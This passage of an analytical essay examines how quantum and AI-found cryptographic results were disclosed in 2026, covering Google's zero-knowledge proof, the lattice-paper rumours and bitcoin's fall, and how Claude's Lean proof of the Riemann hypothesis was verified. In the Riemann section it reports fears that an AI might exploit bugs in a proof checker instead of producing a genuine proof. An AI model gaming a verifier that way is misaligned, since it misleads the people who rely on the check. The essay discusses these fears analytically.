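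Babbush and Neven (2026) mention in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that Google also talked to the US government. They wanted people to know how soon the cryptography would need replacing, but feared that an estimate without evidence could itself damage confidence in cryptocurrencies.

Google had designed two quantum circuits, or sequences of operations for a quantum computer, to carry out the attack. One needed fewer than 1,200 logical qubits, the error-corrected units of quantum memory, and 90 million Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine how long the attack takes. The other used up to 1,450 logical qubits but only 70 million gates. Either would run on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the earlier estimate. Nobody had yet built a machine that could run either circuit, but one that had done its preparation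 in advance could break a key in as little as nine minutes.

The proof concerned the most expensive step in the attack, adding two points on the curve. Babbush and colleagues describe how it worked:

1. Google published a hash of each secret circuit, which committed it to that exact design.
2. A program used the contents of the circuit to generate 9,024 random-looking test questions, so Google could not choose easy ones.
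3. The program ran the circuit on every question, checked the answers, and counted the qubits and gates.
4. Other software produced a short proof that the program had run as written. Anyone could check it without seeing the circuit.

If a circuit gave wrong outputs for more than 1% of all possible inputs, its chance of passing all 9,024 tests would be at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 1 in 2¹³⁰. The attack would still work with a 1% error rate, since those errors would make it fail at most 1% of the time.

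The rest of the calculation is public. The attack repeats the step 28 times, and each repetition needs about 200,000 extra gates to look up numbers in a table. The first circuit uses up to 2.7 million gates, so each repetition needs up to about 2.9 million. The total for 28 repetitions is about 81 million, which is within the 90 million Google announced. Babbush and colleagues acknowledged that, besides the size of the circuits, their proof revealed two facts about the general design, but both were standard in earlier work.

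In April, Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits forged a proof that he had a better circuit than Google's, and Google's checking code accepted it. The code looked up each instruction once to count it and again to carry it out. Ryan used invalid instruction numbers that made it skip the counting, so a circuit with about six million Toffoli gates appeared to have none. He also found that the code let him erase a qubit in a way no quantum computer could. Google fixed both bugs, and neither had affected its own estimates.

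The forgery shows that although readers of such a proof no longer need to take the physicists' word for the result, they still have to trust that the programmers made no serious mistakes. Ryan could find these mistakes only because Google had published the program and clear instructions for using it. Another weakness is that the proof's own security depends on elliptic curves, so a quantum computer powerful enough to carry out the attack could also forge the proof.

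The circuits themselves stayed secret for about two months. In early June, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria published circuits of nearly the same size in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). The table uses figures from Trail of Bits and from *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026), by the security consultant Marin Ivezic.

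| Circuit for one point addition | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Trail of Bits' forgery | 1,164 | 0 reported |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

Gidney's team had not expected the secret to last the year. Months earlier, in a paper about a different quantum algorithm, it had explained a more compact way to multiply numbers, and multiplication is the most computationally demanding part of adding two points. Schrottenloher read the team's earlier papers and saw how the method applied.

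The announcement also drew people to the problem. Gidney mentions that somebody was setting up a public challenge as a direct result, and *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) describes an open competition to build the smallest circuit for the same step. By September, Long, Pender and colleagues had used the competition to develop the circuits in *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026). These appear to need fewer resources than Google's low-gate version, though differences in counting and testing prevent an exact comparison.

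Gidney concluded, "We should just publish openly." He argued that knowing a solution exists can help people find it, and that a proof lets violent criminals know exactly whom to threaten for the details. In April, Ivezic called the proof arguably a stronger check than peer review for this kind of claim, in *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* (2026). Two weeks later Trail of Bits announced its forgery, and in June Ivezic wrote that Gidney was right.

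The zero-knowledge proof worked as intended, and nobody extracted Google's circuits from it. The secret came out because the team had already published the main idea and then announced how well it worked. A zero-knowledge proof would be more useful for a result that gave rivals no such head start and that defenders could respond to quickly. Replacing elliptic-curve cryptography takes years, and Google's own target is 2029, so two months of secrecy helped defenders very little, although the estimate may have persuaded some of them to start sooner.

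## What happened when AI labs held back cryptography findings in 2026?

Google told the public exactly what its secret circuits could do, but in late November 2026 people knew only that AI companies had found something about cryptography, and many assumed the worst. There were two unrelated sets of findings, which made matters worse. Anthropic had written four papers on lattice cryptography, which it published after two weeks. They pose no practical threat to any system in use. Anthropic and OpenAI had also separately found weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on today, and they have not said which systems are affected or how.

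### From a briefing to a rumour

Anthropic briefed outside cryptographers on the lattice papers on 16 November. In *Cryptopocalypse*, the machine learning researcher Ben Recht (2026) says the briefing took place at a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and that people from the cryptocurrency business were also there. Several of the cryptographers later assessed the papers as members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). Anthropic also showed its results to the US government before publishing them.

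Hints soon spread. The Information's *Why Anthropic's Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* mentions vague social media posts by employees and researchers who said they had seen the findings. On 26 November, Thanksgiving Day, Scott Aaronson published an excited blog post about OpenAI's latest papers in theoretical computer science. According to Recht, Aaronson wrote in the post that he was virtually certain AI labs were "sitting on one or more bombshells" in cryptography.

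According to Recht, the claim grew much more specific over the next three days. On Friday somebody posted a rumour that an AI company had cracked RSA with 2,048-bit keys, a common size on the internet. On Saturday a headline in the Guardian said that AI companies were sitting on revelations "that could cause global chaos". On Sunday Elon Musk endorsed the RSA rumour.

The Korean news report *머스크, AI 암호 해독 소문에 "들었다" 했지만 테슬라·스페이스X는 비트코인 안 팔았다* ("Musk said he had 'heard' the AI code-breaking rumour, but Tesla and SpaceX did not sell bitcoin"; 채, 2026) quotes Musk as saying that several people had told him about the rumour. Their accounts add little support if they all heard it from the same blog post. The report found no evidence that anyone had broken RSA or ECDSA, the elliptic-curve signature scheme that Bitcoin uses.

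Aaronson had said only that a finding existed. By Sunday the rumour included a specific system and key size, although nobody had published new evidence. The word "bombshell" probably helped the rumour grow, since a researcher might use it for a surprising theorem that newspaper readers could mistake for a threat to their bank accounts.

### What the lattice papers show

Anthropic released the papers on Monday, 30 November, after Michael DeBono guessed the main paper's title from its hash. CIRG published its assessment the same day.

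A lattice is a regular grid of points, like the corners of the squares on graph paper, but usually in hundreds of dimensions. Lattice cryptography relies on problems such as finding the grid point closest to a given position, which is very hard if you have only an awkward description of the grid. Lattice cryptography is a leading form of post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers but is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

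Some lattices are structured, meaning that they follow a repeating rule, so 256 numbers can stand for a 256 × 256 table of 65,536 numbers. This makes the cryptography more efficient but gives attackers a pattern to exploit. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) accepted that risk in two of its post-quantum standards, ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures.

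Anthropic's main result is a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the algorithm's importance is asymptotic, meaning that it lies in how the difficulty of an attack grows as the lattice gets larger. If *n* is the size of each structured block and the number of blocks stays fixed, the number of steps in the attack is about *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*. This growth, called quasi-polynomial, is far slower than that of earlier attacks.

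An attack can have this advantage and still be useless in practice. As an invented example, suppose an old attack takes 2^(n/2) steps and a new one takes 2^(20 × (log₂ n)²).

| Block size (*n*) | Steps for the old attack | Steps for the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹²⁸⁰ |
| 1,024 | 2⁵¹² | 2²⁰⁰⁰ |
| 8,192 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2³³⁸⁰ |
| 65,536 | 2³²⁷⁶⁸ | 2⁵¹²⁰ |

The new attack is much better for very large blocks but useless for small ones. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both use blocks of size 256 and reach higher security levels by adding blocks rather than enlarging them, so the improvement doesn't apply to them directly.

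CIRG used AI models to optimise the real attack and estimate how much computation it would need. Even for the smallest keys in the two standards, and under assumptions that favour the attacker, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. That number has over 300 digits, compared with about 80 for the number of atoms in the observable universe. CIRG called the scale "galactic". The earlier attacks on these standards need far less computation but are also well beyond practical reach.

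The papers also contain some good news. Anthropic told the reviewers that it had found no better way for an ordinary computer to attack any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Some of its other results strengthened the theory behind them.

CIRG advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, because quantum computers could break the older systems with far fewer resources. For comparison, Google's attack on elliptic curves needs about 90 million (roughly 2²⁶) of its most demanding operations. CIRG also recommended choosing the highest security level each application can support, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and designing systems so that engineers can quickly replace any scheme.

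Experts still disagreed about how much the result mattered. Aaronson thought it meant that some of the main "post-quantum" systems did not deserve the name, and expected the field to turn to unstructured lattices despite their larger keys. Recht called it "a total nothing result", partly because quantum computers powerful enough to threaten encryption don't exist and, in Recht's view, may never. But NIST chose these standards in case someone builds one. CIRG's position seems the most reasonable. CIRG expected researchers to improve the attack soon, but did not know whether the improvements would make the standards easier to break.

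### The warnings of 2 December

On 2 December the NSA told operators of US national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces part of the notice, in which the NSA said that AI companies had disclosed recent discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The NSA also issued a joint statement with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Within hours Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle declared support for the move.

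The government was referring to discoveries separate from the lattice papers that Anthropic had published two days before, but readers could easily have confused the two. A sentence distinguishing them in the original warnings could have prevented three days of confusion. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether the government meant the lattice papers, but noted two clues that it did not. The NSA referred to "companies" in the plural, and its guidance left the lattice standards unchanged. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser wrote on 4 December that the discoveries were separate, and the companies confirmed it the next day.

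Some readers tried to work out which systems were affected from guidance in which the NSA told operators to find and remove several encryption methods. Some of those methods are common in websites, software signing and cryptocurrencies. But the NSA did not say in the guidance that anyone had broken or weakened them, and the government had not approved them for national security systems anyway. The NSA also suggested larger versions of established algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap for systems that operators couldn't upgrade yet.

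More alarmingly, Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, said that Cloudflare had received a briefing on something that was "a big deal", and that people should assume the advice covered anything using RSA or elliptic curves. He may have been describing the secret or just giving sensible advice about what to replace, since a large quantum computer would threaten both systems anyway. According to Segal's *What the NSA's Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*, Musk went further and said that "older protocols are no longer secure".

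Some press coverage also exaggerated the warning. *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* (Tangermann, 2026) said the discoveries suggested an "imminent threat", although the joint agency statement had denied that there was an immediate and widespread threat. By contrast, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. That was true of the public evidence, but the companies were withholding the evidence that would have settled the matter.

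### The fall in bitcoin

The clearest measurable reaction was in the price of bitcoin, whose owners rely on cryptography to prove that their coins belong to them.

| Date | Price | Change since 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| 4 November | About $82,000 | – |
| 30 November, before the lattice papers | $59,600 | – |
| 3 December, lowest price that morning | $50,926 | −15% |
| 5 December | Below $41,000 | −31% or more |

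Bitcoin's fall on 3 December came the day after the government warnings. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026) reports that brokers and exchanges closed more than $2.2 billion of cryptocurrency bets within 24 hours because traders could no longer cover their losses. James Butterfill, head of research at the investment company CoinShares, attributed a significant part of the selling to fears about cryptography. According to a news report that Tsai quotes, a few hours after the warning somebody emptied four wallets that had been untouched for almost 17 years, moving 50 bitcoins from each to more secure addresses.

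Two days later, Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026) put the price at about half its level on 4 November. More than half of that loss had come before the lattice papers appeared, and the rumours had been public for only the last four days of that period. Investors had been leaving bitcoin for other reasons, so the sharp drop straight after the warnings is a better measure of the panic than the whole month's fall, though traders might have sold some bitcoin that week anyway.

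Some investors may also have had sensible reasons to sell, even if they believed none of the rumours. The bank Standard Chartered halved its forecast for Bitcoin's price in 2027 to $100,000, because Bitcoin has no central authority that can order an upgrade and its users might take a long time to agree on one.

### How serious did each statement say the threat was?

In their joint statement of 5 December, the companies finally distinguished the two sets of findings. They said the undisclosed weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, had always existed, and were unrelated to the lattice papers. NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected. The companies had told the government promptly and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when.

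By then the public had three official descriptions of the danger.

| Statement | Main audience | Description of the threat |
|---|---|---|
| NSA notice, 2 December | Operators of national security systems | "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" |
| Joint agency statement, 2 December | Businesses and the public | Not "an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography" |
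| Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December | The public | Not "an immediate threat to the public" |

All three statements can be true, because "significant" describes how much damage a threat could do and "immediate" describes when. Suppose an embassy sends a message that must stay secret for fifteen years. A foreign government records the encrypted message today and learns to read it eight years from now, seven years too early. The threat was never immediate, but the embassy could have prevented the harm only by changing its encryption before sending the message. The NSA said adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

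In that sentence, the NSA also grouped the new discoveries with existing concerns about quantum computing and called the combination significant, without saying how serious the discoveries would be on their own.

Both reassurances are narrow. The agencies denied that the threat was both immediate and widespread, which would leave room for an immediate threat to a few systems or a widespread one some years away. The companies denied only an immediate threat to "the public". The companies' lawyers and the government had presumably reviewed every word, but it would be a mistake to read a hidden admission into the wording. British officials, who confirmed an undisclosed discovery, said there was "no immediate threat", without either qualifier.

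The companies' plans suggest more urgency than their public statements. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several more years to replace the cryptography in their own systems, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done sooner. A June executive order gave US agencies until 2030 or 2031 to protect their most important systems, and until 2035 to finish. A company is unlikely to rush such an expensive job just to make a statement look sincere, though two AI companies can probably change their software faster than a government.

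The NSA had another reason to act that week. Its own post-quantum programme had a deadline on 1 January (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*), so some of the notice may have been an ordinary reminder. Even so, a cryptography researcher told Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

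### Was the embargo a mistake?

Recht argued on 1 December that Anthropic had no need to keep the lattice papers secret, because nothing would have happened if it had posted them online and boasted about them on Twitter. Instead, according to Recht, the company and its "cryptographer friends" let the rumours spread and caused an unnecessary panic. Recht thought this especially hard to excuse in a company that talks so much about safety and has close ties to people who worry about information hazards.

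He was right that the papers contained nothing an attacker could use. But a bank that read only that AI had found a quantum attack on the new standards might have stopped replacing its old encryption, which is easier to break. Because the reviewers had two weeks' notice, they were able to publish a cost estimate and advice against delaying such replacements on the same day as the papers. CIRG said that it welcomed this kind of research from AI companies, "with responsible disclosure of the results".

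That is a good reason for a short embargo, but not for continuing one after the secret has leaked, which was Aaronson's complaint. In the four days between his post and the papers' release, Anthropic could at least have said that the lattice attack was impractical.

Anthropic would have found the larger rumour harder to deny. The company has not said when it found the undisclosed weaknesses, but the government announced them only two days after the lattice papers came out, so Anthropic probably knew about them by the weekend. If so, it could not honestly have reassured people that it had found nothing affecting the encryption they were using.

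Recht wrote the day before the government warnings and treated the lattice papers as the whole secret. The warnings undermined that view because there was another discovery, as Aaronson had suspected. They also make it doubtful that earlier publication would have prevented the panic, since Bitcoin's sharpest recorded fall came when the lattice papers were already public.

Aaronson defended his refusal to lie to readers, a policy he said he had followed throughout 21 years of blogging. He says he also tried to explain that the result he knew about posed no imminent danger. In response, hundreds of people insulted him online, one demanded that his university fire him, and another asked an antisemitic question about his background.

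Nobody deserved that treatment, and refusing to lie is easy to defend. Declining to answer would not have kept the secret either, because readers who expect a blogger to answer everything would have noticed. That defence is weaker for the remark that started the rumours. If Recht is right that it appeared in the original post, Aaronson raised the subject before his readers could ask. He could just as truthfully have called the finding "an important theoretical result" instead of a bombshell.

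Goldwasser (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026) was more concerned that the alarm would lead people to restrict the research itself. She supported responsible disclosure when defenders need time to assess a discovery and respond, but she distinguished caution about publishing from slowing the research down. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have openly tried to break it and failed. She also doubted that a few AI companies, or one country, could keep mathematical discoveries to themselves, so restricting legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

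She shared a Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for work on the foundations of cryptography. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a financial interest in public confidence in the field. Her argument doesn't depend on that interest, and it is more plausible because two companies found weaknesses within the same few months.

In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser to defend testing their models on cryptography. They gave less attention to her point about open scrutiny, which their undisclosed findings have not had. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Unless the companies make exceptions for academic cryptographers, those safeguards could slow the kind of research Goldwasser wanted to protect.

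### What outsiders can check

Anthropic put the lattice papers in a public repository, so anyone who knows enough mathematics can check them. They can also repeat CIRG's cost estimate. It is harder to judge Anthropic's report that it found no better attack on other lattice systems, since a failed search is reassuring only if it was thorough. CIRG therefore asked AI companies to publish what they had tried, which systems they had failed to break, and how much effort they had put into each.

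Outsiders have little evidence of the undisclosed weaknesses beyond testimony. Two competing companies, three US government bodies and British officials all say there is something to disclose, so the discovery is very unlikely to be invented. Their agreement is weaker evidence of how serious the weaknesses are, because the officials may all be relying on what the companies told them.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026) points out that neither the companies nor the US government has said which standards are affected, or whether the discoveries break them or only weaken the assumptions behind them. The public also doesn't know whether Anthropic and OpenAI found the same weakness. If they did, it would be a clear case of rediscovery and a reason to expect others to find it soon.

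The joint statement did not include a hash of the findings, so if an academic publishes the same weakness next year, the companies will need other evidence that they had it first, such as their reports to the government. They also did not name a date or event after which they would publish. By mid-2027, they should at least be able to say whether they have replaced their own cryptography on time.

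Other organisations can follow the advice without knowing the withheld findings. A hospital can list where it uses older encryption and ask its suppliers when they will replace it. But without the details, it can't tell which systems to fix first.

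## Are cautious announcements overlooked?

The cryptography findings of late 2026 got wide attention, even though Anthropic and OpenAI described them carefully and withheld most of the evidence. People notice possible threats to their money. A cautious announcement about something less frightening may get far less attention, which is a problem if the developer wanted somebody to act on it.

People can overlook an announcement in three ways. Suppose a meter company posts a notice that AI has found serious faults in household electricity meters. Some householders never see it, and others take it for an advertisement. A third group believes it and installs the repair, but doesn't realise that an AI able to break into meters could probably break into boilers and door locks too. Publicity would reach the people who never saw the notice, but the doubters need evidence, and the third group needs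 somebody to explain what else is at risk.

### Does cautious wording cost attention?

Scientists and press officers often worry that journalists will ignore a modest claim. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) checked whether this happens in health research. They collected 462 press releases issued by twenty leading British universities in 2011, the papers behind them and 668 resulting news stories. They looked for three kinds of claim that went beyond the paper: advice to readers, causal claims based on correlations, and conclusions about people from research on animals, cells or simulations.

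| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated after an exaggerated release | News that exaggerated after an accurate release | Exaggerated releases that got coverage | Accurate releases that got coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% | 59% | 52% |
| Cause from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% | 57% | 50% |
| People from non-human research | 36% | 86% | 10% | 50% | 43% |

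Journalists mostly repeated claims as strongly as the press releases stated them. The last two columns, which are more relevant to a cautious developer, show that exaggerated press releases got coverage about seven percentage points more often in every row, but differences of that size could easily be due to chance. For advice, the 95% confidence interval ran from 6 points less coverage to 21 points more. The study therefore rules out a huge increase in coverage from exaggeration, but not a moderate one. Press officers might also exaggerate most when a study is dull, which would hide some of the benefit of exaggerating.

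The same team also studied caveats, such as a warning that a study can't show cause and effect. In the 2014 data, 69% of press releases with a caveat about causation got coverage, compared with 51% of those without, though few releases had one. In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) studied press releases from prominent journals. Caveats were linked to more coverage for causal claims (63% against 47%) but less for advice (48% against 56%), so they were not consistently linked to less coverage.

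A randomised trial is better evidence, because the researchers decide which press releases are cautious. In *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), Adams, Challenger and colleagues divided 312 health press releases from nine press offices into four groups. They left 89 as a control group. In 64 they matched the headline and main claims to the strength of the evidence, in 79 they added an explicit statement about whether the study could show a cause, and in 80 they did both. The caveats did not reduce news coverage. In experiments on readers published the same year, Lewis Bott and colleagues found that caveats in news stories conveyed caution without making the stories less interesting.

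Some of this probably carries over to AI, because technology journalists also work quickly from text that companies give them. A company that states its claim accurately therefore has a good chance of accurate coverage. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that Claude had made progress on a problem about prime numbers, and stated plainly that Claude had not resolved the Riemann hypothesis. *Scientific American* gave the story a prominent headline, *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, and explained the real result underneath.

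The comparison is weaker in other ways. The health studies mostly counted whether a press release led to at least one news story, and a famous AI company can nearly always get one. A health caveat also tells readers how far to trust a paper they can look up, whereas a company that withholds its method or evidence gives them nothing to look up. The trial shows that journalists tolerate caveats, but it didn't test how they respond to secrecy, and nobody seems to have run a similar trial on AI announcements.

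### Papers that waited decades

Even a complete publication can go unnoticed for a long time. In 2015 Qing Ke and colleagues examined the citation histories of 22 million scientific papers to find "sleeping beauties", which other researchers ignored for years and then cited heavily.

Their measure starts with a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its most-cited year. For each year in between, they divided the paper's shortfall below the line by its citations that year (or by one if it had none), then added up the results. A paper whose citations rise steadily from zero to 40 a year over two decades scores zero because it never leaves the line. A paper with no citations for twenty years and then 40 in the next scores 380.

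Ke and colleagues found no clear boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, and concluded that delayed recognition was not exceptional. One of their examples is a 1935 paper on quantum mechanics by Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen, which physicists began citing much more in the 1990s. Einstein's fame evidently didn't prevent the delay. Many other papers became popular when researchers in a different field found a use for them.

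This is mainly a failure to see what a result implies, and more publicity in 1935 might not have helped. Ke and colleagues could also study only the papers that people eventually noticed, because the citation record of an equally good paper that is still unnoticed looks the same as that of a bad one.

### GPT-3, ChatGPT and the Mathematical Olympiad

The public took about seven weeks to notice GPT-3. OpenAI posted its paper on the model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, in late May 2020. Specialists read it at once, but it had little to interest other people because it reported the model's abilities mostly as benchmark scores. In June OpenAI began letting selected people use the model. In July some of them posted demonstrations that spread widely, such as a program that wrote the code for a web page from a description in plain English. On 19 July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,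 tweeted that the GPT-3 hype was "way too much".

The model hadn't changed between May and July. People paid attention when they could watch it do something they understood.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT modestly too, calling it a "research preview". Its underlying model was similar to ones that software developers had been able to use for months. According to Altman, a million people signed up within five days. The modest label made no visible difference, because anyone could try the chatbot for free and see what it could do. A company that withholds a model can't convince people this way.

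A company that waits can also lose the chance to be first. In July 2025, unreleased models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI announced its result on 19 July, after three former medallists had marked the answers. DeepMind had the contest's own coordinators mark its answers and announced two days later. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said it had waited because the organisers wanted the students to receive their applause first. OpenAI said it had waited until after the closing ceremony.

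OpenAI got the first headlines, although DeepMind had the better evidence. The press soon reported both results, so DeepMind lost very little by waiting. A smaller laboratory might have lost more, since journalists have less reason to write about an unknown group that matches a famous group's result two days later.

### Four pages on a personal website

Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis quietly, in a four-page note he put on his own website on Friday 20 November 2026, with a link to the proof as computer code. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math* (2026) reports that he had made the discovery late the previous Sunday and asked Dario Amodei whether he could announce it. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public for the first time, and he published the note the day after trading began. Anthropic did not reply to the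 news agency's request for comment.

The note's central claim was modest: "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof". In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Kit Yates writes that this understatement sent shivers down his spine. The rest of the note was less restrained, and described how Claude "flew, and danced, and sparkled" near the end.

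People noticed the announcement within hours. By 12:08 that afternoon, Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee had posted that mathematicians were "humming with excitement", though Anthropic's shares were down about 12% (*Anthropic mathematician claims to prove Riemann hypothesis*, 2026).

Other mathematicians could check the proof almost as quickly, because Alpöge had written it in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of an argument. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) is a log of the checks Sutherland ran at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. By 16:43 UTC on the day of the announcement, he had compiled all 175,187 modules without an error. An independently written checking program accepted the whole proof at 19:05, and another, called con-leche, did so at 21:19 after running for just over three minutes.

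A formal proof can still mislead people. The code might state the hypothesis incorrectly, prove some other theorem, or exploit a fault in the checking program. The next day, the volunteers who maintain Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, published *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which describes how they ruled out these possibilities. They used Mathlib's own definition of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted, and two separate programs confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved matched it. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same output. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

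So nobody had to read the 17 million lines of code. Mathematicians only had to trust the checkers, the short statement of the hypothesis, and the definitions it uses.

Alpöge's timing was lucky, because sceptics would have had more reason to doubt his result if he had announced it in June. During 2026 AI models had become good at finding bugs in Lean's checking software, and some people feared that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. The programmer Joachim Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he spent much of his early parental leave that summer looking for a remedy. After abandoning his first attempt, he created con-leche, which comes with a mathematical proof that it will never accept a false theorem.

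Some people doubted it anyway. Chu (2026), in *We are materially and tactically in a bad position*, called the announcement conveniently timed for Anthropic's finances and argued on the same day that Lean certificates alone could not be trusted. Chu considered extensive peer review the real test, and it looked nearly impossible without a readable paper. The objection about timing was fair, but it concerned Alpöge's motives, which didn't affect the checks already running. Chu was right that almost nobody understood the proof. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich told the Associated Press that he expected it to satisfy him because it had passed the computer check, but that he still had to work through it himself.

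The reception also supports the finding that journalists repeat whatever they receive. Alpöge had written that the explanation in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, and news stories and blogs repeated the figure. Three days later he admitted that it was a joke. The real length was about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026).

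### 722 manuscripts in one day

OpenAI had taken the opposite approach on 6 October. It gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematical problems and published 722 manuscripts at once, sorted into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). News of the release spread widely among mathematicians, but individual results in it were much harder to notice.

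If a mathematician needs two days to judge whether one group of papers matters, judging all 372 groups would take 744 working days, or about three years. The papers ranged from number theory to mathematical physics, so no one person would attempt this, but each field has a limited number of people who can judge its share, and they have other work.

The papers were also harder to trust than the Riemann proof. Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026), which summarises an article in The Verge, reports that OpenAI had formalised 300 main results in Lean, against 719 manuscripts it then counted (about 42%). Within two days, the public record showed that more than a dozen manuscripts had been revised and three removed because of a sign error. Readers therefore had to ask whether each unformalised result was right before asking whether it was important. Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) reports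 that mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

Formal checking doesn't solve the problem of volume either, because it can confirm that 300 results are true but can't identify which five a mathematician should read first. Neal McBurnett downloaded all the Lean proofs in the release and confirmed that they were internally consistent, "not that I understood any of them", as he puts it in *After the heroes* (2026).

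Mathematicians treated the Riemann proof very differently. McBurnett lists what people did with it in the first ten days, mostly with AI's help. A group at Anthropic rewrote the code in about 300,000 lines, roughly 1/58 of its original length. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist, published a 265-page explanation and then a 45-page outline of the shorter version. Others produced a 73-page account and an interactive map of the argument. Mathematicians had to divide this kind of effort among OpenAI's 372 groups of results, and six weeks after the release Chu wrote that people still hadn't absorbed an enormous number of them.

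Some of OpenAI's results reached readers with the right expertise, such as Alpöge for the Stepanov determinant. A less fashionable result might take much longer to reach such a reader.

A large release can hide a result almost as well as withholding it. If one of 700 technical reports that the meter company published on the same day described the faults, the company could truthfully say that it had warned everyone. There is no sign that OpenAI wanted to hide anything, and it had an obvious reason to show how much its model could do. But a rule that only required companies to publish dangerous findings would still let a less honest developer hide them this way.

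### Believing a result but missing what it implies

Before 20 November, mathematicians and forecasters had seen AI solve one famous problem after another and mostly believed the results, but few concluded that the Riemann hypothesis was next. Häggström (2026) points out in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that only days before the proof, the central estimate on the forecasting website Metaculus for when the question would be settled was 2035. About a month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. By then, OpenAI had already published its proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis.

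The Metaculus figure overstates the surprise a little. Mowshowitz notes that many forecasters don't update their predictions, so the group's real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035. But he also quotes a Claude forecast that put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05% and classed any estimate above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated.

This mistake was partly understandable. As the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky observed, people could reasonably suspect that AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. *Scientific American* wrote in August that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". That may well have been true of the mathematics, but a reader who took it as a forecast for the next three months would have been badly wrong.

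People who accept the Riemann proof still disagree about what it means. Yates doubts that it will change many people's lives directly and is mostly interested in what will become of mathematicians. Häggström, also a mathematician, considers the future of his profession a minor matter. He argues that an AI this good at mathematics may soon be good enough at AI research to improve itself, which would leave little time to prevent a disaster. In 2024, two years before he helped to verify the proof, Sutherland similarly said that an AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis was "not one I'd want to meet".

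In Yudkowsky's version of the argument, the methods behind the proof should work for anything that people can definitely test, including attempts to improve AI. Much depends on how quick and inexpensive the tests are. A computer can check a Lean proof in minutes, whereas testing a new training method may take weeks on expensive hardware. The proof is therefore decent evidence that AI will speed up the parts of AI research with quick, clear tests, and weaker evidence about the rest. METR's estimate of Anthropic's recent acceleration is more direct evidence, but far fewer people have heard of it. It has no famous name attached, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind it.

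### What decides attention

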